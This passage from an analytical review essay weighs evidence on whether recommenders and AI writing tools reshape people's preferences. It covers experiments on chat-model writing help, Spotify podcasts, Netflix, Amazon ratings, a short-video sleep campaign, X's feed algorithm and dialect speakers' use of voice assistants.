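A recommender that trains on the thumbs-up for Blink-182 will raise its estimate for a song the listener hates. Cen and colleagues also point out a problem for companies that compare two algorithms. If the new one gets more likes, users may enjoy its suggestions more, or they may enjoy them less and be clicking "like" more often to change them. A service that started telling users "your likes improve your recommendations" might also see a jump in likes with no change in enjoyment, and its logs from before and after the change would no longer be comparable.

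### Writing with a model

When people use a chat model, their responses often include text that the model wrote. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom for their views on three political propositions each. Participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three chat models then wrote its own version of the paragraph, based on the rating, the reasons or the finished paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

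Participants changed the model's text in only 23 per cent of cases, usually slightly. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had already written, so convenience can't explain the preference. In just over half of these cases, they said the model's version better reflected their opinion.

About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI might be involved, rated the versions and their writers on scales from 0 to 100. The model's text made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and readers found it 23.4 points more informative. The differences were smaller, but still present, when the model only had to improve or rewrite a finished paragraph.

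Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. To test whether they were just unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 writers and warned some of them about it, both before they edited and before they chose. The warnings had no reliable effect on their edits or their choices. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but this goes a little too far, because a general warning does not show a writer which sentence in her paragraph overstates her view, and she may well assume that the warning applies to other people.

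The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. The readers judged how the writers came across, and a writer who submits an overconfident paragraph about immigration may be as unsure as she was before. Her choice isn't an adaptation to scarcity either, since she had both texts in front of her. She may just think the model writes better.

In a third study, the researchers had a model produce several drafts and automatically picked the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the model's text fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Readers tend to see clear and confident writers as more extreme, so the selected drafts had also lost some of the clarity and confidence that writers liked. A developer who trained later models on writers' choices would therefore reward exaggeration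 along with clarity.

### Essays in someone else's voice

In a smaller experiment, heavy users of a chat model did notice a loss. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to work alone, and 55 could use a chat model however they liked. About half of the 55 took little or no text from it. Compared with people who worked alone, the heavy users described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. They were just as satisfied with the result, although they didn't report struggling less.

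Heavy users were also 69 per cent more likely than people who wrote alone to write an essay that took no side. But the researchers assigned only access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money has more reason to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

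Chat models made people sound more extreme in the British study and more neutral in the American one, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the British study, the models always received the writer's position and had to argue for it. The American essay question was open, and a model given no position to defend may well present both sides.

To see what writers would have done without a model, Abdulhai and colleagues also studied 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models changed the essays more and in a common direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut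 pronoun use by 31 to 56 per cent. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

Sometimes the meaning changed too. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar wrote the opposite, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

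No student had the chance to reject that sentence, so the comparison is evidence of what models write, not of what people accept. It does make one condition for an adaptive preference more plausible, because a student who wants light corrections that preserve her voice may find them hard to get, at least from models like these three, which newer ones have since overtaken. The comparison does not show whether she would come to prefer the tidier prose. To test that, researchers could have a random half of a class write with a model for a term, then ask the whole class to choose between tidy and more personal texts. Population-wide changes in vocabulary cannot replace this experiment, because people can pick up a word without liking it better.

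### What people think of asking

A person may also get less from a chat model because she never asks for more. Psychologists call the tendency to see only the familiar uses of a tool functional fixedness. In the classic demonstration, people trying to mount a candle overlook the box that holds their tacks because they see it only as a container.

Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, looked for this tendency in 450 people who used ChatGPT for a task such as ranking three diets or three kinds of home insulation. Beforehand, the participants said how far they expected ChatGPT to be able to fulfil each of 18 kinds of request. Frequent users of search engines expected less of its ability to summarise information, and frequent users of voice assistants expected less of its step-by-step instructions and its help with decisions. People who had used ChatGPT more expected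 more of it on ethical questions and open-ended searches.

"Trapped" is a strong word for these results. The correlations are all about 0.1 in size, so how often people used a tool accounts for roughly one per cent of the variation in their expectations. The researchers also asked people about their past use rather than assigning it, so expectations could have affected use instead. For example, someone who doubts that a chat model can summarise a report has a reason to keep using a search engine.

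Participants had to send at least four prompts before they could finish the task. When an answer fell short of their expectations, they wrote more detailed prompts and varied their language more, which suggests that people respond to disappointment by trying harder. But they could not give up early, whereas the man who stopped asking for sources could close the window at home after the first dead link. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people come to lower their expectations.

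Requests that people never make are a form of latent demand. A user who thinks a chat model is a kind of search engine may never ask it to summarize her lease, though she would love a summary. The model would have to mention that it can write one. Liu and colleagues similarly call for systems that signal their abilities.

### Beyond a single session

Several of these experiments used random assignment, so their results show a causal effect of what a system shows on what people then do, which no usage log provides. This is evidence for the first link of the loop, but it doesn't establish an adaptive preference in the strict sense, because none of the researchers took an option away from people for a while, gave it back and checked whether they still wanted it.

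A single session would probably be too short for that anyway. In the earlier calculation about charts and jazz, at the slower speed and with each song counted as one round, forty chart songs would lower a listener's appetite for jazz only from 0.600 to 0.588. No experiment with a few hundred people would detect that change. An experiment that found no effect could have missed one that becomes large over months of listening. It is also possible that an effect on ratings that appears within minutes could be gone by the next day.

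Participants who receive a fixed payment tend to stay until the end of an experiment. On a real service, the people who most mind inaccurate predictions can leave. Konstan thought that a system that lies would gain some influence in the short term but lose trust in the long term.

Retraining is the hardest part to study in a laboratory. Cen and colleagues kept their songs random because a player that learned from each participant would have given everyone a different sequence, and a change in clicking could then have come from either the songs or the instructions. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to a player that learns or one that does not. This would measure the effect of the whole feedback loop, but separating the listeners' contribution from the player's would take further experiments.

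## Field experiments and usage records from recommender platforms

A company that runs a recommender can change what hundreds of thousands of people see for weeks and log what they choose. Most published experiments test whether recommendations narrow what people consume. Fewer show what people do once something scarce becomes easy to find. People who already wanted it should then start choosing it at once, while those who had lost their taste for it should not.

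Studies seem to conflict on whether recommendations narrow what people consume. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) cites some in which recommendations broadened what each person explored but concentrated demand across the population, and others in which they made each person's consumption more uniform. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how variety can rise for each person while falling across the population. Four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then gets all four to consume A and B, which doubles each person's variety and halves the population's.

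### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

In their own experiment, Holtz and colleagues found the reverse. They studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the platform. For two weeks in spring 2019, these users had a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of their home page. For about half of them, a neural network chose the ten podcasts on the shelf, based mainly on the music they played. The others got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

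Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29 per cent, but it also made each listener's podcasts less varied. The researchers measured variety with the Shannon entropy of the categories a listener streamed,

H = −Σ s ln s

where s is each category's share of her streams. H is 0 for someone who streams only comedy and about 0.69 for someone who splits her streams equally between comedy and sport. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average was 11.5 per cent lower with the personalised shelf. At the same time, listeners became less like one another. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories departs from the average mix rose by 6 per cent, and the Gini coefficient for the thousand most-streamed podcasts fell from 0.69 to 0.64. Listening therefore narrowed for the individual and broadened across the population.

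The individual narrowing is the less certain of the two results. The personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, so the listeners in the two groups were not fully comparable. The researchers tried to correct for this using age, gender and length of membership, and still found a drop among people who would have listened either way. But the extra listeners streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, and nearly a third of podcasts have more than one category tag. Someone who plays a single podcast tagged as both comedy and education scores 0.69, the same as the listener who divides her time between comedy and sport. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the drop comes from podcasts with fewer tags.

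Variety also fell by 3 per cent in streams that began outside the home page, which the researchers take as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. The drop may instead come from listeners who discover a podcast on their home page and then play the next episode from their library.

The weeks after the experiment are a better test of whether tastes had changed, because both groups then saw podcasts equally often. The differences in how much people streamed, and in how varied their streams were, shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. If the personalised shelf had narrowed people's tastes, some of the gap should have remained. However, people had little exposure to the shelf, which vanished as soon as they streamed or followed one podcast. Spotify also removed the shelf for a while after the experiment and then brought it back in a less prominent place, so people had fewer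 chances to show a lasting taste. The result is evidence against a durable change after two weeks with one shelf, but it does not show what years of narrow recommendations might do.

The studies probably conflict partly because they used different comparisons. Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which introducing a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across the population. In the Spotify experiment, the control group already had recommendations, and everyone in the same demographic group got the same ten recommendations, so almost any personalised list would spread listening more widely.

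Usage records without random assignment are harder to interpret. Holtz and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis of Spotify logs by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people listened more broadly when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose. Listeners with broader habits were also less likely to leave, so the average variety among those who stayed could rise even if no one's habits changed.

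### Netflix with other recommenders

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates what Netflix viewers would watch if the company replaced its recommender. The researchers fitted a choice model to the viewing of about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025. For each user and day, the model computes a value for each of roughly 7,000 titles from what the user has watched before, and adds a bonus if the title is prominent on the user's home page. The researchers then changed the recommendations in the model and simulated the users' choices.

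They measured concentration across the population with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. The index is 0.01 if viewers divide their time equally among a hundred titles, and at least 0.25 if one title accounts for half of all viewing.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in viewing | Change in concentration index | Change in Gini coefficient |
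|---|---|---|---|
| Titles at random | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

By the first measure, the current recommender concentrates viewing far less than the older method or a list of hits does, and barely more than random choice. Barlacchi and colleagues also found in simulations that narrowing across the population depends heavily on the algorithm. The Netflix figures describe the audience as a whole, so they cannot show whether individual viewers watch a narrower range.

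The model treats the value it computes from a viewer's history as her own preference, separate from the effect of today's recommendations. But she built up that history on a service that was already recommending things to her. If the service has changed her taste over the years, the changed taste counts as hers, and every simulated alternative starts from it. The 4 per cent loss from going back to matrix factorisation is therefore an estimate for viewers with their current tastes, which might have been different if the service had used the older method all along.

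To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, it made one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent in each group and others less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The experiment also carried out the first step of a test for adaptation by making some kinds of title scarcer for randomly chosen people. Netflix could complete the test by following these viewers after restoring their usual recommendations.

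Netflix has also tested real improvements to its recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements increased total viewing and people's reliance on recommendations. They moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and had little effect on viewing of the most obscure ones.

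The researchers' explanation is based on how much data each title has. When the system has only weak evidence that a viewer would like a title, it tends to recommend a hit instead. A better algorithm needs less evidence, so it can recommend a moderately popular title that already has a fair number of viewers, but an obscure title may still have too few. If they are right, better algorithms will first reduce the problem of missing feedback for moderately popular titles, and a viewer whose favourite film is truly obscure may wait a long time to benefit. Netflix employed or paid the researchers on both studies, and neither study shows what people would watch if they had never had a recommender.

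### Amazon readers who changed their minds

A recommender could also make it harder for people to show that their tastes have changed. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposed a measure of this difficulty, called the barrier to exit, and illustrated it with MovieLens ratings. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied the measure to two decades of Amazon book ratings.

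Rystrøm gives each reader a score for each category, such as thrillers, by adding up the reader's star ratings in a given period, with each book weighted by how well it fits the category. The reader's usual range is the average of her recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. She counts as having changed her preference if her score goes above this range and later falls below it. The barrier is the sum of her scores between those two points. If her thriller scores in those periods are 8, 9 and 7, the barrier is 24. A higher barrier is meant to indicate that the reader had to put in more effort before her change of taste registered.

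The data contain about 51 million ratings by 15 million people from 1998 to 2018, but only about 50,000 people had rated enough books and changed in the required way. Among them, the barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over twenty years, after adjusting for the number of ratings they gave. Rystrøm does not regard this as a "smoking gun". There are few observations from the early years, the people in the analysis are unusually active reviewers, and Amazon probably learns more from purchases and browsing than from ratings.

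The link to recommendations is weaker still, because the calculation uses no data on what Amazon recommended. The barrier would also rise if readers became more generous with their ratings. Ten five-star ratings add up to 25 per cent more than ten four-star ratings, and adjusting for the number of ratings does not remove that difference. The measure also leaves out everyone whose score never fell. If recommendations kept a reader so attached to thrillers that she never gave them up, she would not appear in the results. The trend could therefore overstate or understate Amazon's influence.

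A 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Rystrøm describes, shows why a comparison group matters. MovieLens users came across a slightly less varied set of films over time. The decline was smaller among users who followed the recommendations than among those who did not. People may settle into their tastes with or without a recommender. But the users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

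### A campaign for sleep that kept people awake

The most direct evidence of what happens when a platform widens its supply comes from a campaign with a different purpose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily viewers. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. In 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

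From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these sleep videos a small boost for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, adding a constant to each video's score between one and five in the morning. The boost did not guarantee that a user would receive a sleep video, and it stopped once they had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the ordinary recommender. About 18 per cent of the first group received a sleep video, compared with 2 per cent of the second.

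The campaign was meant to send people to bed, but late-night use that week was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. These averages include the many users who never received a sleep video. For those who received one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93 per cent of the average among everyone without a video. That average includes people who never open the app at night, so the increase relative to these users' own usual late-night use must have been smaller.

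The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers also calculated the effects from weekly totals, which gave slightly lower figures for the campaign week.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

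Several checks support the claim that the boost caused the increase. The two groups had used the app about equally in the week before the campaign. During the campaign, the boost made no difference to people who stayed off the app between one and five in the morning. It also did not affect the time people spent on live streams, which are separate from the video feed. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before, late-night use fell by about 2 per cent. That could be chance, or the videos may have worked as intended on people who did not already stay up late.

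### How a brief boost could have a lasting effect

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that censored feedback had hidden the mistake. The boost acted as forced exploration, and users' responses provided the missing evidence.

Their model adds a reason why ordinary data might never correct the mistake. Suppose a feed with 60 per cent jazz would suit a listener best, but the service estimates 40 per cent and supplies that. New data move the estimate to

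m = (1 − ω) × 0.4 + ω × 0.6

where ω, a number between 0 and 1, is larger the more informative the data are. Changing a recommendation policy has costs, so the service acts only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold, say 0.05. Routine data with ω = 0.1 move it to 0.42, and nothing happens. A campaign that shows people more jazz might raise ω to 0.5. The estimate then moves to 0.5, the service changes its policy, and the listener keeps getting more jazz after the campaign ends.

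If the service combined its routine data across periods, four periods would provide enough evidence to cross the threshold in this example. The mistake can last only if the service discards small signals or if routine data contain almost no information about the missing category. The model allows for complete censoring of the category, but the platform's feeds already contained an average of about eight celebrity videos a day.

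The feed changed after the campaign, as the account requires. The researchers sorted videos into 38 categories and compared the two groups' recommendations over the next eight weeks. In the group that received the boost, the share of gaming videos was 3.9 per cent higher, that of anime 2.5 per cent higher and that of celebrity entertainment 0.6 per cent higher. The share of videos about books was 2.4 per cent lower and that of videos about cars 1.8 per cent lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in the feeds of its keenest viewers tended to gain most.

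These figures are good evidence for the learning link of the loop. A random difference in what people saw for one week led to different recommendations for two months, on a live platform rather than in a simulation. The figures show less clearly what the recommender learned. If people had been missing celebrity content, it is odd that the group received only roughly 0.2 more celebrity videos a day but 1.2 more gaming videos. Luo and colleagues think the system updated its estimate of people's taste for entertainment in general. The sleep videos may also have kept people on the app for longer at night, when they watched a lot of gaming videos, and the recommender may have learned from those.

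The researchers also divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before. They expected the greatest change in the middle, because people at the top already received plenty, and for people at the bottom the system's low estimate of their interest was either correct or too firmly set to change. The estimated change was largest in the middle, at 1.7 per cent, but the differences between groups are well within what chance could produce. The prediction for the bottom group is also convenient, because one could just as well expect the greatest change among people who had seen the least if missing feedback was the problem.

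### Whether the videos found a taste or created one

Luo and colleagues take seriously a rival explanation, that the sleep videos may have worked as advertisements, so that the campaign created the demand it seemed to reveal. A viewer who sees a favourite actor at two in the morning may want to watch more of that actor, and then more entertainment of the same sort.

To separate the accounts, the researchers split the number of videos people watch into two factors:

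videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people watch

If the platform recommends ten celebrity videos and a viewer watches three, she watches a share of 0.3. Better recommendations should mainly change the number of videos recommended in each category, with increases in categories related to celebrity content. Advertising should raise the share she watches, most of all in those same categories.

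The share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost every category. This rise had no clear relation to how close a category was to celebrity content (p = 0.23), but the change in recommendations was clearly related to it (p < 0.001). The two slopes differ by roughly 2.7 standard errors if treated as independent, so the contrast is probably real, even though comparing a significant result with a non-significant one can mislead. Luo and colleagues conclude that advertising alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. They think people watched more of what was recommended because the recommender also became better at choosing videos within each category.

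This is a reasonable case against an advertising effect with no learning by the recommender, but it is weaker against a combination of advertising and learning. Suppose a sleep video makes a viewer keener on celebrities, so that she would now watch four of the ten videos instead of three. The recommender responds by sending her fifteen, including some that suit her less well, and she watches four and a half. Her share is back at 0.3, while the number of recommendations has risen. The data would look as if the recommender had only discovered her existing taste, even though the video had changed it.

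The researchers also consider whether the videos made people fonder of the platform as a whole. They point out that viewing of live streams did not rise and that the boost affected at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, but they accept that they cannot fully rule out this possibility. A future campaign could help settle the question by freezing the recommender for half of the people who get the boost. If their late-night use also stayed high for weeks, the videos must have changed the viewers, whereas an immediate drop would mean that the lasting effect came from the feed.

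Either way, the viewers' response in the first week fits latent demand better than a lost taste for this kind of entertainment. But nothing in the experiment shows that these viewers had once had more celebrity content and then lost access to it, so it could not have tested whether a lost taste recovers. The opposite result would also have been ambiguous, because exploration that finds no demand may have come too late, as in the calculation about charts and jazz.

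The experiment may also understate the effect. The recommender learns from all users together, so some of what it learned from the group with the boost may have affected the other group's recommendations and made the two groups more alike. Luo and colleagues expect this spillover to be small, because only a tenth of users had the boost and each person's recommendations depend mostly on their own history.

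### Switching a feed on and off

Another way to lift a constraint is to replace the recommender with a feed that doesn't predict what people like. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

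Turning the algorithmic feed on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning it off had no comparable effect. The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following the same accounts.

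The experiment does not show that a preference fails to recover once its cause has gone, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two comparisons involve different people, and those who had avoided X's default feed may react to it differently from those who had stayed with it. More importantly, switching the algorithm off does not entirely remove its influence, because a chronological feed draws on the accounts a person follows, and the algorithm may have led her to some of them. To find out whether her views would return to what they were, researchers would also have to undo the algorithm's effect on which accounts she follows.

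The same problem affects earlier null results. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, a large study during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change during the study. This result does not rule out that the algorithm affected their attitudes when they first encountered it, possibly years before.

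Experiments that add slanted recommendations avoid this problem, at least partly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes a study in which people watched real videos on a site built to resemble YouTube. Short-term exposure to recommendations designed to form filter bubbles had limited effects on polarisation, for the issues and setting studied. This is evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly transforms people's politics. But tastes in entertainment may be easier to change than political opinions, and habits may take longer to form than any of these studies lasted.

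Luo and colleagues also cite a more drastic intervention, an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2020, that paid people to deactivate Facebook. They group it with the chronological-feed trial as interventions that reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. A fall in use does not show whether anyone's taste in content has changed. A person may use Facebook less because she has found other things to do, and still want the same posts when she returns. Her choices after returning are more informative, but her feed may still start from a profile that the platform built before she left. A better test would give returning users a varied feed that ignores their old profile, and compare their choices with those of similar users who never left.

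### Why more viewing need not mean greater welfare

Luo and colleagues describe the recommendations after the sleep campaign as better matched to what users want. Their evidence is that people watched more. This inference follows from their model, which assumes that consumption always rises as the feed gets closer to a user's preference. The assumption may be reasonable for predicting viewing, but it means that the increase in viewing cannot confirm that viewers were better off.

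There is a specific reason for doubt in this case, because the platform ran the campaign after judging too much late-night viewing unhealthy. By its own standard, the extra use was harmful. A viewer at three in the morning can sincerely want the next video and also wish she were asleep, the kind of conflict between desires that Brown describes. The harm to the average user may be slight, since 2.18 per cent of 1.8 hours is less than two and a half minutes a day, but the increase was concentrated among people who were already awake. Luo and colleagues leave the welfare question open and suggest that future studies combine such experiments with surveys or measures of well-being.

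In Aridor and colleagues' model of Netflix, more viewing can go together with less benefit. Each title has a true value to the viewer, and a recommendation adds a bonus that affects her choice. She watches if the sum is greater than zero, the value of doing something else. Suppose a film is worth −1 to her and the bonus is 2. She would go to bed without a recommendation, but with one she watches the film, so viewing rises even though the film is worth less to her than going to bed. She is still better off if the bonus represents the effort of searching that the recommendation saved her, but worse off if it represents the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen.

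The researchers also point out that better recommendations can lower the average quality of matches without harming anyone. Suppose one viewer switches from a hit worth 5 to her to a lesser-known film worth 7, and another, who would have watched nothing, watches something worth 1. Both are better off, but the average value of what people watch has fallen from 5 to 4. So neither total viewing nor average satisfaction per title reliably measures welfare. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about welfare, although they expect people to stay subscribed longer if the service is good for them.

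In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, turning on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Life satisfaction depends on so much else that a study could easily miss a modest benefit or harm from a feed. A narrower question would be more sensitive. For example, the short-video platform could have asked a random sample of viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up.

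## Surveys and interviews on lowered expectations

Researchers can seldom tell from a log of requests to a voice assistant whether someone has stopped wanting a thing or has only stopped hoping for it, but they can ask. The people most worth asking are those the system serves badly, since their situation is closest to the deprivation that Sen had in mind. Speech recognition is a good place to look for them. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) cites a test of recognisers from five large companies, which got up to twice as large a share of words wrong for African Americans as for white speakers of standard American English.

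The invented dialect speaker from earlier first changed how she spoke to her assistant and later stopped wanting it to understand her dialect. Studies have found that real dialect speakers often make the first change, but have found little clear evidence of the second.

### Four dialect communities in the United States

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) analysed answers from 215 people who speak varieties of American English that speech recognisers handle poorly. They were mainly African Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Latino people in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. Participants filled in an online questionnaire or answered the same questions aloud between July 2023 and August 2025.

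One question let participants tick any number of things they do when a device fails to understand them. The most common was repeating the request, at 82.8 per cent. In Atlanta, 58.1 per cent said they changed the way they spoke or code-switched (moved from one language variety to another). At the other three sites, more specific options replaced this one, and 72.9 per cent said they spoke louder, 71.3 per cent slowed down, 66.7 per cent enunciated more and 59.7 per cent changed their words. Across all four sites, 26.5 per cent imitated the voice assistant and 21.9 per cent got another person to operate the device.

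Almost half, 49.8 per cent, ticked "I just stop using it". Liang and Wassink count this as complete discontinuation, but a person who gives up on Siri for the evening and tries again the next day could tick it too. All the participants also reported regularly using voice technology, so the sample probably contains few people who had given it up. An earlier study that Liang and Wassink cite gives more direct evidence of exit, since about 76 per cent of the people who found the effort and worries of voice assistants excessive ruled out ever going back.

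The questionnaire also asked how often people expected voice recognition to understand their dialect or accent correctly. Of the respondents, 27.6 per cent answered "always" and 53.7 per cent answered "often", which the form explained as 75 per cent of the time. So over 80 per cent expected the technology to understand them at least 75 per cent of the time.

| Site | Say the technology ignores their background | Stop using it when it fails | Expect it to understand them at least 75% of the time | Would give voice samples to improve it |
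|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 44.2% | 47.7% | 83.5% | 61.9% |
| Gulf Coast | 52.5% | 36.1% | 77.0% | 85.2% |
| Miami Beach | 62.8% | 55.8% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Tucson | 72.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| All | 53.5% | 49.8% | 81.3% | 75.5% |

These people had adapted their behaviour, but most had apparently not adapted their expectations. This is most striking in Tucson, where four in five participants stop using the technology when it fails, yet three in four still expect it to work most of the time. Expectations were ten percentage points lower in Tucson than in Miami Beach, but this means little because it amounts to two or three people in a group of 25.

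How much we can conclude from this depends on whether participants used "expect" to state a demand or make a prediction. A teacher may demand homework on Monday, and in that sense expect it, while being fairly sure that half the class won't hand it in. If participants were stating a demand, their answers show that they still want the technology to understand them, but not that they think it will. If they were making a prediction, they still thought it would understand them, although some may have had in mind the careful speech they now use with machines.

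An expectation of being understood 75 per cent of the time is also not obviously high, since an assistant that misunderstands one request in four is a poor one. Nearly three quarters of participants did not expect to be understood every time. Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, and they didn't ask what people had expected before they first used a voice assistant. Someone whose expectations had fallen from 100 to 75 per cent would still count as having high expectations.

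Other answers are better evidence that people still want what they are not getting. Three quarters said they would give voice samples to help improve recognition of different dialects, and 63.3 per cent said they would pay for a service that recognised them better. Someone who no longer cared would have little reason to do either. However, people who agree to take part in a study of voice technology are probably keener on it than most people, and the researchers recruited some of the Atlanta group at a conference of Black engineers. One Atlanta participant had learned to adjust their dialect for the machine but still wanted not to have to, saying, "I wish I could just speak normally."

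### Who is at fault

Many of the people Liang and Wassink interviewed knew that the technology was not designed with them in mind, but blamed themselves anyway. A participant in Tucson knows the fault lies elsewhere, yet always wonders "what am I doing wrong" when a device fails, never whether the device needs fixing. One in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

Self-blame fits naturally with high expectations, because a person who believes that the device works for everyone else has reason to suspect herself when it fails. Liang and Wassink make a similar suggestion about advertisements that promise natural conversation. These speakers have lowered their opinion of their own speech rather than their expectations of the device. That is not an adaptive preference, but it could help to produce one. If a speaker gave up on her dialect out of shame, her preference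 would be doubtful evidence of what is good for her.

Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were also the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the dialect speakers who keep using a product, and whose voices its maker can record, will disproportionately be those who blame themselves for its failures.

Mengesha and colleagues report how many people blamed themselves, which Liang and Wassink don't. Their 30 participants, all African American, kept a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Only five (17 per cent) blamed errors on the way they spoke or misspoke, while nine said the technology wasn't designed to pick up accents and slang. All but two had changed how they talked to get better results.

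The last figure, 93 per cent, is not an estimate for African Americans in general, because the researchers chose the 30 participants from a much larger survey and included only people who had experienced errors and believed the way they spoke had caused them. This selection makes it more interesting that so few blamed themselves. Most connected the errors to their speech but held the technology responsible.

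Relatives can also blame the user for a system's errors. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) describes a grandmother who used Siri to phone her family because she found the iPhone's screen difficult. Siri kept calling the wrong people, sometimes at night. Her family assumed Siri must be working and pressed her to say the commands properly. On a later visit, they discovered that she had been saying them correctly. They replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught her to use speed dial, so she stopped using Siri for reasons that had little to do with her own wishes.

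### Expectations that had already fallen

Wenzel and Kaufman reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Liang and Wassink. They interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of whom spoke several languages, and concluded that poor service had led users to recalibrate their expectations so fully that they no longer outwardly wished for products that could fully understand them. When participants described an ideal assistant, they did not ask for a completely fluent or multilingual one. One thought a multilingual assistant would be too difficult to develop, and asked only that assistants recognise accents "to some extent, not to 100 percent". Another, who mixes Spanish and English, didn't blame his phone's dictation feature for failing, because its language was set to English.

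This evidence doesn't justify the word "fully". The second man also said he would like an assistant that knew even a little Spanish. The first believed there were limits to what engineers could build, and people often ask for less than they want when they think the rest is impossible. If he had an assistant that handled all his languages well, he might use them all. A third participant had not lowered her demands at all. The researchers asked her to write a break-up letter to Alexa, and in it she asked why she should have to bend over backwards to be understood when her friends with all-American names got better treatment.

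Some people keep using an assistant because leaving is awkward. One participant wrote in his letter to Siri that he was tied to it only because of Apple and would switch to Google's assistant the day Apple allowed it, so his continued use didn't indicate satisfaction or resignation.

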